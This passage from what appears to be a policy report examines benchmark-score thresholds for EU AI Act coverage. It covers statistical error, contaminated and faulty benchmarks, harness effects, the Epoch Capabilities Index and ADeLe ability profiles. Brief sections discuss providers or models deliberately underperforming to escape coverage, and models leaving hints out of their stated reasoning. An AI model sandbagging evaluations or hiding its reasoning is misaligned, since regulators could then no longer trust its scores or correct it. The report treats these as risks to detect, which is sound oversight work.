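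A provider can also only forecast a benchmark score before training the model. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) shows why such forecasts are difficult. On a multiple-choice test, the score depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answer and to a few specific wrong ones, and the probabilities of the wrong answers are hard to predict from scale. The score is therefore better suited to correcting the compute presumption than to replacing it.

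### Cheaper and simpler versions

Running every benchmark on every model would be wasteful, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in tiers, with illustrative cut-offs. They would clear any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, which most providers already run. The others would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that advanced past this stage would take the remaining, more expensive tests and receive an overall score.

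The tiers work well on the study's own data. The first clears 19 of the 33 models, and none of the nine that reach GPT-4o's score is cleared at any stage. However, the second tier's wording is ambiguous about whether a model must fall below both cut-offs or just one to be cleared. Claude 3 Opus, with 44% on GPQA-diamond and 38% on MATH-level-5, would move on to the next stage under one reading but not the other. The tiers could also miss a specialised model. One that scored 64% on MMLU-Pro and matched OpenAI's o3-mini on everything else would have an overall score of about 2.7, the third highest in the table, but the evaluator would clear it before calculating that score.

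The proposal also includes a simplified version, which puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the results. The regulator could use the PCA weights, which are almost exactly a quarter each, or set its own. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 63.8%, and the same nine models reach the threshold. Anyone can check an average by hand, and a company's lawyer can understand what it means. The simplified version looks like the better basis for a legal rule, unless a later set of benchmarks produces very unequal weights.

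The regulator would need to update both versions every six months, replacing benchmarks that are no longer useful and revising the threshold and the testing instructions. Raising the threshold would release some older models from coverage, which fits the Act's comparison with the most advanced models. But a provider that needs a year to develop a model would have to plan for a threshold that the regulator has not yet set.

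### How stable is the ranking?

In an annex, Hobbhahn and colleagues change the data in various ways and check whether the models stay in the same order. They measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Since 33 models make 528 pairs, a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 pairs are in the opposite order.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
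|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study prints both) |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

The authors conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but they call their analysis preliminary. The overall ranking looks stable, but a coverage decision depends on whether a model scores above or below a threshold, and the annex does not report how many models crossed it in the tests. Mistral Large scores only 0.05 below GPT-4o. The smallest amount of noise tested, 2.5 points on each benchmark, moves a model's score by about 0.13, so Mistral Large would cross a threshold fixed at GPT-4o's score about a third of the time.

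A stable ranking can also be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 ranks 31st of 33, although DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3, which ranks fifth. It did badly because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The data also include an implausible score of 73.3% on MATH-level-5 for Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, which puts it just above o1-preview. The paper describes its data as a proof of concept with many known failures, and a few missing entries were filled in with estimates.

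An automated evaluator could catch some of these failures. DeepSeek-R1 scored 7% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing gives about 25% because each question has four options. A result so far below chance almost always means that the test went wrong. The evaluator should then report no valid result, because a score of −2.66 would imply that one of the strongest models in the table lacks high-impact capabilities.

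### A model just above the threshold

Suppose a new model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, 48% on GPQA-diamond, 60% on MATH-level-5 and 80% on HumanEval. It passes both tiers, and the formula gives it a score of 1.10. With GPT-4o as the reference, the rule covers the new model because its score is 0.11 above the threshold.

Some of that margin could be luck. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions, so its standard error here is √(0.48 × 0.52/198), or about 3.6 percentage points. Multiplying by the coefficient of 3.27 gives 0.12 on the final score. HumanEval has 164 questions, Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* lists 1,324 questions for that benchmark, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000.

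| Benchmark | Questions | Result | Contribution to score | Standard error of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 70% | 1.82 | 0.01 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 48% | 1.57 | 0.12 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 60% | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 80% | 1.58 | 0.06 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | |
| Total | | | 1.10 | 0.14 |

Because the errors are independent, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.14. The margin of 0.11 is therefore only about 0.8 standard errors. If the model's true score is 1.10, roughly one test in five would put it below 0.99, and the rule would miss it. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the two shortest benchmarks, and GPQA-diamond, which has the largest coefficient, contributes more than the other. The simple average does slightly worse on this model. It gives the model 64.5% against GPT-4o's 63.8%,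 with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the chance of a wrong verdict is closer to three in ten.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the calculation treats the questions as independent, while a model's answers to questions on the same topic tend to be right or wrong together. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing benchmark results, cites work in which standard errors that allow for related answers are more than three times as large as those that assume independence. GPT-4o's own score is also uncertain, which matters if the law requires a model to be as capable as GPT-4o rather than to reach a fixed score of 0.99. Errors in both scores would then count, and the chance of a wrong verdict on this model would rise to about 28% if the two sets of errors are unrelated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which reduces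 the error because both models tend to get the same questions wrong.

A guard band would deal with some of this. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 2%, and with a standard error of 0.14 officials would clear only models that score below about 0.71. They would then have to review three more models from the JRC table: Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro.

The formula makes the verdict easy to explain. Compared with GPT-4o, the model scores 12 points higher in mathematics and 4 points higher on GPQA-diamond, but 10 points lower in programming and about 4 points lower on MMLU-Pro. If its mathematics result were the same as GPT-4o's, it would score only 0.82 and fall outside the rule. This tells a reviewer to check the mathematics result first and shows the provider that it is the one to contest.

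### What repeated runs can fix

Under the study's protocol, testers would run GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval three times each and average the results. They would set the models to answer with some randomness, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Averaging reduces the effect of this randomness on the score, but not the effect of which 198 questions GPQA-diamond contains.

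For the model at 1.10, the benefit of repeated runs depends on how consistent its answers are. If it gave the same answers every time, three runs would leave the standard error at 0.14. If chance alone decided whether it got each question right, three runs would cut the standard error to about 0.08 and the chance of a wrong verdict to about 8%. Real models are somewhere in between. To make the margin twice the standard error without relying on repeated runs, the regulator would need about six times as many questions, including nearly 1,200 of GPQA-diamond's difficulty. Such questions are slow and expensive to write, and they would also need to be the right difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a test with questions of similar difficulty is good at separating models near that level and poor elsewhere. A regulator who cares about one threshold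 should therefore choose questions that models near the threshold get right about half the time.

The American standards agency NIST, in guidance described by ExecutiveGov, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is its expected performance on a wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is closer to what the Act requires, because the Act is about capabilities. If a law instead defined coverage by the fixed set, enough runs would settle whether each model was covered. But repetition can't correct a wrong answer key, leaked questions or a badly configured test, which will produce the same error every time.

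### Benchmarks wear out, and some are faulty

The JRC's four benchmarks were already close to their limits when the study came out. OpenAI's o3-mini, the top model in the table, scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5, and according to the study, HumanEval plausibly no longer separated the best models. Vals AI, which publishes benchmark results, has archived its own MATH test, on which the top models solved more than 90% of the questions. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a benchmark is usually useful for one to three years.

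A perfect model would score 4.90, and a model with 95% on all four benchmarks scores 4.39. This ceiling does little harm while GPT-4o is the reference, because every strong model scores well above 0.99. But the Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so the threshold has to rise into the range where these benchmarks are least reliable. Near the ceiling, a few mislabelled questions can account for much of the difference between two models. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its maximum, which could be too late if the labels are faulty. They would let the regulator lower the assumed maximum in such cases.

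SWE-bench Verified was meant to add a harder test to the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair would fail.

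The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original repair, or details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, but this finding makes its own earlier scores less credible.

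Faulty tests lower a model's score and can cause misses in a coverage decision, while leaked answers raise it and can cause false alarms. These errors are unlikely to cancel out, because a model that has seen the answers also knows the unstated details that the faulty tests check for. A regulator could therefore cover a model because it had seen the benchmark and clear another that programs equally well but had not seen it. The JRC study suggests using 50 of the 500 problems to save money. A random sample of 50 would contain about eight of the faulty problems that OpenAI found, and the score of a model that solved half of the 50 would have a standard error of 7 percentage points.

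Replacing a benchmark does not always fix the problem either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. A regulator that had adopted it at one six-month update would have had to reverse that decision at a later one. Each update therefore needs its own audit, in which people read the questions and the failed answers before the new benchmark affects anyone's legal status.

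Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that providers can assess their own models, but publishing a benchmark also lets its answers get into training data. They suggest that a regulator could keep hidden test sets as well. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a similar NIST programme, which tests models on data their developers cannot see. It would be sensible to let providers use public questions for an early check and to keep hidden ones for models near the threshold, where a leaked answer is most likely to change the verdict.

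### One model, two scores

A benchmark result also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and controls its tools and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model under two harnesses on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none, so on this test memory affected the score more than reasoning effort did.

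ARC-AGI-3 is not one of the JRC's benchmarks, but the choice of harness can also change scores on any other test of agents. A rule that covered models above 80% would cover Astra under one harness but not the other. The gap between the two scores is far larger than the sampling error on a few hundred questions, and about four times the 10-point noise in the JRC's robustness tests, which the JRC considers a big disturbance.

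Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that a coverage test only has to rank models, so it doesn't need the best possible harness. They propose a standard one with a few basic tools for running commands and editing code. But a better harness helps some models more than others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that harness changes nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%. Similar changes raised Astra's score on a different set of games by about 60%. A standard harness without preserved reasoning can therefore give too low a rank to a model that depends on it, even though the model will have that feature when people use it.

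It is probably better to test each candidate with both a standard harness and its provider's own, and to use the higher score to decide coverage. The reference model would need to be tested the same way. Otherwise the evaluator could repeat a mistake that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes in press reports, including The Next Web's own launch coverage. Reporters compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures came from different harnesses. An automated evaluator that collects published scores should therefore store the harness with each score and not compare scores from different harnesses.

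Testing twice is expensive. ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 on each run of Astra, while the JRC study suggests $1,000 as a rough limit for one benchmark. Regulators could test twice only those models that the cheaper tests cannot rule out.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a threshold scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with worn-out benchmarks by separating the scale from any particular test. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines results from 41 benchmarks, and models do not all have to take the same ones. The approach comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

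expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For example, the original ARC-AGI benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% and one with an ECI of 150 about 72%.

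Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is. Epoch sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A regulator could place a threshold at 150 and keep it there as benchmarks are replaced. It could also raise the threshold as frontier models improve, without rebuilding the scale.

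The index comes with a measure of uncertainty, which the JRC formula lacks. Suppose a model has an ECI of 152, with a 90% interval from 148 to 156. The probability that its ECI is above 150 is then about 80%, and an official can apply the cost rule directly to that probability. The interval reflects how much a model's results vary across benchmarks, so it captures more than the chance variation from the choice of questions.

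Some independent evidence supports the scale. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from benchmarks for agents, ranks 74 models in much the same order as the ECI, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement). That is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but the two rankings could easily disagree about the order of two similar models near a threshold.

The ECI has a problem as a legal threshold that the JRC formula does not. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, scores may shift slightly as new results arrive, even for models whose own results have not changed. A provider could therefore come under the rule because somebody tested another company's model. The regulator could avoid this by using a frozen edition of the index for each decision. It would also want to run the calculation itself, because Google DeepMind, whose models such a rule would cover, funded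 the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and members of its safety team helped write it. The code is public, and Epoch has full rights over the index.

### What a single score leaves out

Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the index and finds that the first component captures about half the variance, well below the 69% in the JRC data and the nearly 80% that Ruan and colleagues found. The datasets and methods differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Epoch's collection is broader and includes more tests of agents. Four exam-style benchmarks may make ability look more one-dimensional than it is.

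Models score high on the second component in Epoch's data if they are good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest and GPT-5 lowest. Epoch describes the component as only borderline significant and treats it as weak evidence that abilities improve together partly because developers work on all of them at once, and not just because a single underlying ability drives them.

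This matters for coverage because a developer could then improve one dangerous skill without raising the total much. Epoch acknowledges in its FAQ that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. One response is to calculate separate scores, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, or to give reviewers a profile of abilities. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another JRC study (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025), proposes combining a capability trigger with safety benchmarks for specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The more expensive safety tests would be for models that pass the capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. The second condition matters because a specialised model might never reach the general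 threshold.

### The incentive to score low

Developers normally want high benchmark scores because they attract customers, but a coverage threshold gives some developers a reason to want lower ones. The model at 1.10 would fall outside the rule with seven fewer correct answers on GPQA-diamond. Under the tiers, it would fall outside if its MMLU-Pro score dropped from 70% to just below 65%, regardless of how well it could do on the other tests.

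Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways a provider might lower its model's score. It could make the model less competent, either in general or on one benchmark, or it could elicit less than the model's full ability during the test. To address the first, they would forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower scores, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations. To address the second, they rely on detailed testing instructions. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the methods the provider claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count.

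They also expect reputation to discourage both, since a low score makes a model look bad to buyers. This would work best if providers had to use the same score for regulators and buyers. Otherwise, a company could file a modest result from a standard test and advertise a much better one from its own setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the 99.9% from ARC-AGI-3, not the 62.7%. That was not improper, but it shows that a company will choose the higher number when it wants to impress. An automated evaluator could easily compare every filed score with the provider's public claims and request an explanation whenever the public figure is much higher.

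The countermeasures are weaker when the model itself deliberately underperforms. Published tests show that this can go undetected, so the regulator should not be limited to the provider's own methods. It should be free to use stronger prompts, better tools and further training, and to count the best result.

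## Ability profiles that show a reviewer why a model was flagged

If a reviewer sees only that a model scored 1.10 against a threshold of 0.99, they can't tell whether the score came from chemistry, programming or a memorised exam. Listing the benchmark results helps a little, but most benchmarks mix several abilities, and their names don't reliably show which ones. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for separating the abilities, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It rates how much of each ability a question demands, then finds how demanding the questions can get before a model starts to fail.

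In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scores 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning. A regulator's conclusion about whether the model "can reason" would therefore depend on which benchmark it picked. On ADeLe's scales, a typical GSM8K question has a level of 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logical reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard questions are around 4 and sometimes 5. The model's levels are 4.5 and 4.3, so both scores are about what one would expect.

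### Rating the questions

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, or written scoring guides. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds, and five are for knowledge of broad fields such as the natural sciences. The other two are for features that make a question harder without demanding more ability. These are atypicality (how unlikely it is that something similar has appeared in books or online) and volume (how long the question takes to complete). Each rubric has a scale from 0 to "5+", with three example questions for every level. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.

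About one person in 10^(l − 1) should be able to answer a question at level l, so one in 1,000 at level 4 and one in 10,000 at level 5. A threshold based on these levels could be much easier to write into law than one based on a principal-component score, because a legislator can understand "questions that one person in 1,000 can answer". For now, though, the figures are a rule of thumb that Zhou and colleagues used when writing the rubrics. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a way to calibrate them using questions with known human results and a language model that helps adjust those results to the world population.

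OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. The researchers also used the ratings to check what each benchmark measures. They count a benchmark as measuring an ability if its questions have an average level of at least 2 for that ability and a standard deviation of at least 1. MMLU-Pro, one of the four benchmarks in the proposed EU score, meets both conditions for only one of the six kinds of knowledge and reasoning it is supposed to measure, namely applied sciences such as medicine and law. The researchers chose these cut-offs themselves, and a benchmark can fail just because its questions are too similar in difficulty. Even so, an official should not assume that a high MMLU-Pro result means strong reasoning.

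### From success rates to a profile

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by how much of that ability each one demands. They leave out any question that demands more of something else, since a model might fail it for another reason. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is essentially the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the model's profile.

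After this filtering, 3,785 questions remain for measuring the knowledge of natural sciences of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model answers 62% of them correctly, and its ability is 4.3. If testers added 500 copies of every level-5 question, its average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change. Adding other models to the study would not change the ability either, though it could change a principal-component score.

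The profile is least reliable for the models regulators care about most. The battery has very few good questions at level 5 or above, so the best models' ability estimates above 5 are extrapolated from the fitted curve. The researchers also force every curve towards zero success at level 20 and give that artificial point half the total weight. The strongest of the 15 models in the study is OpenAI's o1, from 2024. In a 2026 note, the method's developers, who call themselves the ADeLe Team, acknowledge that much more powerful models have appeared since they designed this version, and they want others to help extend the scales.

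A regulator would also have to add its own rubrics, because none of the 18 covers engineering a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. The profile shows what a model can do but not what it tends to do, which would matter for a rule about deception, for instance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ADeLe rubrics in work on measuring such tendencies.

### Can a language model rate the questions?

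Five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings. The researchers drew 50 questions for each of the 18 scales, and three of the five rated each question independently. They settled small differences by majority vote and discussed larger ones until they agreed. They measured agreement with r_WG, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones would. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the human raters before discussion and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the human consensus, where it ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

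If the researchers computed the index in the usual way for two ratings on a six-point scale, an average of 0.86 still leaves a typical gap of about 0.9 of a level between GPT-4o and the consensus. Over hundreds of questions, gaps of that size matter mainly if they are mostly in the same direction, which the agreement index can't show. The human raters had also helped to develop the method, so outsiders might agree less.

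Language models can also conflate criteria that people keep separate. *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, found that language models' ratings correlated with human ones at 0.77 for preserving meaning but only 0.28 for simplicity. The models' ratings of these two qualities correlated with each other at above 0.8, compared with 0.25 for people's ratings, even though the models gave coherent-looking reasons for each rating. ADeLe may have a similar problem. Its ratings for learning and abstraction correlate at more than 0.8 with two other scales, which could be due to the questions themselves or to how GPT-4o rates them. A regulator could find out by having people rate the same questions and checking whether the correlation is as high.

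Zhou and colleagues also tried other raters. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, averaged 0.83 against the human consensus, and a small Llama model averaged 0.74. A regulator could therefore store a copy of a rater with public weights and use it for years without depending on a company that might change or withdraw its model.

### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, on the 18 ratings and the guessing number. They compared it with a random forest trained on averaged word embeddings (numbers representing the words in a question) and with a Llama model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions.

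Their main measure is the AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also report the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

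| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |
| Calibration error, familiar tasks | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Calibration error, new benchmarks | 0.037 | 0.121 | 0.114 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the fine-tuned Llama model at telling successes from failures, although they give more accurate probabilities and need four seconds of training instead of 300 hours on a graphics chip. They outperform the Llama model on unfamiliar tasks, which often matter to a regulator because some tasks are too expensive or dangerous to run.

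An AUROC of 0.747 is still too low to decide coverage, and the AUROC for the strongest model, o1, is lower. In the preprint of the same name, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that it falls from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for a general audience, reports "~88% accuracy" for the method on new tasks. This figure is probably the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and an AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are right.

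### An invented summary for a flagged model

A profile gives a reviewer more information than a single score, but 18 numbers alone don't explain why a model was flagged. The table below illustrates a one-page summary. The model, the rule and all the figures are invented.

| Part of the summary | Illustration: "Model K" |
|---|---|
| Rule | Covers any model whose levels in natural sciences, logical reasoning and quantitative reasoning are all at least 4.5 |
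| Verdict | Covered, with a probability of about 90% |
| Margin and uncertainty | The lowest of the three levels is 4.7, in natural sciences. This is 0.2 above the threshold, with a 90% interval from 4.45 to 4.95 |
| Abilities that decided it | Natural sciences 4.7, logical reasoning 4.9, quantitative reasoning 5.0 |
| Sample task at level 4 | Predict how a given mutation changes the speed of an enzyme. Correct in 8 of 10 runs |
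| Sample task at level 5 | Work out a reaction mechanism from a set of rate measurements. Correct in 3 of 10 runs |
| Not tested | Laboratory work, images, software tools, further training, deliberate underperformance |
| What would reverse the verdict | A retest on unpublished questions that puts natural sciences below 4.5, or evidence that the automatic rater placed the science questions more than 0.2 of a level too high on average |

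A reviewer can see at once that natural sciences is the ability to check, because the other two are further from the threshold. Based on the last row, the reviewer could have a second rater, human or automatic, go through a sample of the science questions, because a lean of 0.2 of a level is small compared with the typical gap of 0.9 on a single question. The interval from 4.45 to 4.95 would not reveal such a lean, because it covers only chance variation in the model's answers.

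The summary also gives the developer of Model K something specific to contest, as the EU's duty to give reasons requires. The developer could argue that the level-5 science questions had leaked into the training data, or that the rater had mistaken long questions for difficult ones.

### Do people review machine advice well?

The earlier calculation of when to send a model to a reviewer assumed that the reviewer gets the answer right. Experiments on people who work with machine advice suggest that this assumption is optimistic.

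*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as a coverage reviewer's work does. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

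This is a good argument for dividing the work between the evaluator and the official. An official is unlikely to estimate a model's level in natural sciences more accurately than a well-run evaluator, and will probably make the estimate worse by adjusting it on instinct. But the official may be much better at noticing that the rule concerns laboratory help and the test had only written questions. The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly involved short tasks, such as classifying images or texts. A reviewer with a week and the power to order a new test might do better.

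In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI. More than 1,500 online participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. They had help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only its answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. On some tasks, people with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement and made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

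Newer experiments with language models had similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions along with a language model's answers. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. People were better at judging the answers when the explanation's wording reflected the model's confidence.

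Reviewers may also fail to notice that they need help. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use AI on 20 problems from the law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that took the test without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Checking a sample of an official's decisions is therefore a better way to judge their accuracy than asking how sure they are.

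Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the advice much quicker than solving the maze. The summary for Model K should therefore link each number to the questions and answers behind it, rather than describe the model's "sophisticated scientific reasoning", which an official couldn't check. With those links, an official could open twenty of the level-5 science questions, see how the model answered them and confirm the count within an hour.

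The harm a persuasive summary can do depends on which verdict it supports. In the 500-model example, 19 of the evaluator's 43 flags were right. If reviewers confirm 70% of flags with only a score and 85% with a persuasive summary, whether or not the flag is right, the summary adds about 2.9 correct confirmations and 3.6 wrong ones. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the benefit of the extra correct confirmations far outweighs the harm of the wrong ones. An equally persuasive summary that clears a model would be dangerous, because a reviewer who accepts it too easily could let a covered model through. Regulators should therefore require stronger evidence in summaries that clear models near the threshold than in those that flag them.

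### Convincing summaries and faithful ones

A summary written by a language model can easily convince readers without being faithful. A summary is faithful if it reports the evidence accurately and gives the reasons that actually produced the verdict.

ADeLe itself has a gap of this kind. The random forest that predicts best does not use the readable profile at all. It learns directly from the question ratings and the model's past results. In the supplement to the Nature paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) also tried predicting success from the profile with a simple formula. For each scale, they subtract the question's level d from the model's ability a and convert the difference into a probability,

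σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))),

which is 50% when the two are equal. They then take a type of average over the 18 probabilities and the chance of guessing the answer. On familiar tasks, the best version of this formula has an AUROC of 0.757, against 0.839 for the random forest, and its calibration error is about ten times as large (0.106 against 0.011).

This is partly because averaging hides a decisive weakness. Suppose a model is three levels below what an open-ended question requires in logical reasoning and three levels above what it requires in everything else. The logical reasoning term alone gives the model about a 5% chance of success, but the average is 68%. An official who reads the profile sensibly would expect the model to fail.

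The random forest also relies on atypicality, volume and the guessing number, which an official would not think of as abilities. It reaches 0.742 on familiar tasks with only those three and 0.827 without them, so the real abilities and fields of knowledge carry a lot of information. But good predictions alone don't prove that the abilities named in a summary explain a model's success.

The simplest way to ensure that the stated reasons are the ones behind the verdict is to calculate the verdict from the numbers that the reviewer sees. The rule for Model K does this, and anyone can check it by comparing three levels with 4.5. The levels can still be wrong if the rater is biased or the model underperforms on purpose. A regulator could also run the random forest as a second opinion and send the model for more tests if the forest and the rule give different verdicts.

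If a language model writes the summary, the regulator can test it by changing the evidence. If the regulator lowers Model K's results in natural sciences until its level is 4.4, the summary should reverse its verdict and name that ability as the reason. Changing the results in social sciences, which the rule doesn't use, should not change the verdict. If the summary still describes the model as good at chemistry after testers replace those results with random ones, it is not describing the evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* applies a similar idea in its shuffled-evidence reports, with human reviewers as the judges.

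Another test is to plant a reason that the writer should not use. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A regulator could add to some files the developer's name or a note that a senior official expects the model to be cleared. If these additions change verdicts and the summaries don't mention them, the summaries leave out part of the reasoning.

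To measure whether reviewers notice errors, which these tests do not, the regulator can add summaries with known errors to the reviewers' normal workload, such as a verdict that contradicts its own numbers or a plainly wrong sample answer marked correct. It should record how often reviewers catch the errors and how often they overturn correct summaries, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. With 100 planted errors and a true catch rate of 80%, the measured rate would usually be within about 8 percentage points of the true one. Running the same trial with scores alone would show whether the summaries are worth the effort of producing them.

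## Deciding whether a modified model is a new model

Companies often build on a model that someone else trained. They fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), merge its weights with another model's, or distil it into a smaller model. If the original is covered by a regulation, someone has to decide whether the result is covered too, and which company has to comply.

### The one-third criterion

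In the EU, whether a modified model counts as new depends first on who modified it. The European Commission regards everything a provider does to its own model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider that fine-tunes its own covered model therefore doesn't have a new model, but it must keep the existing model's documentation and risk assessment up to date.

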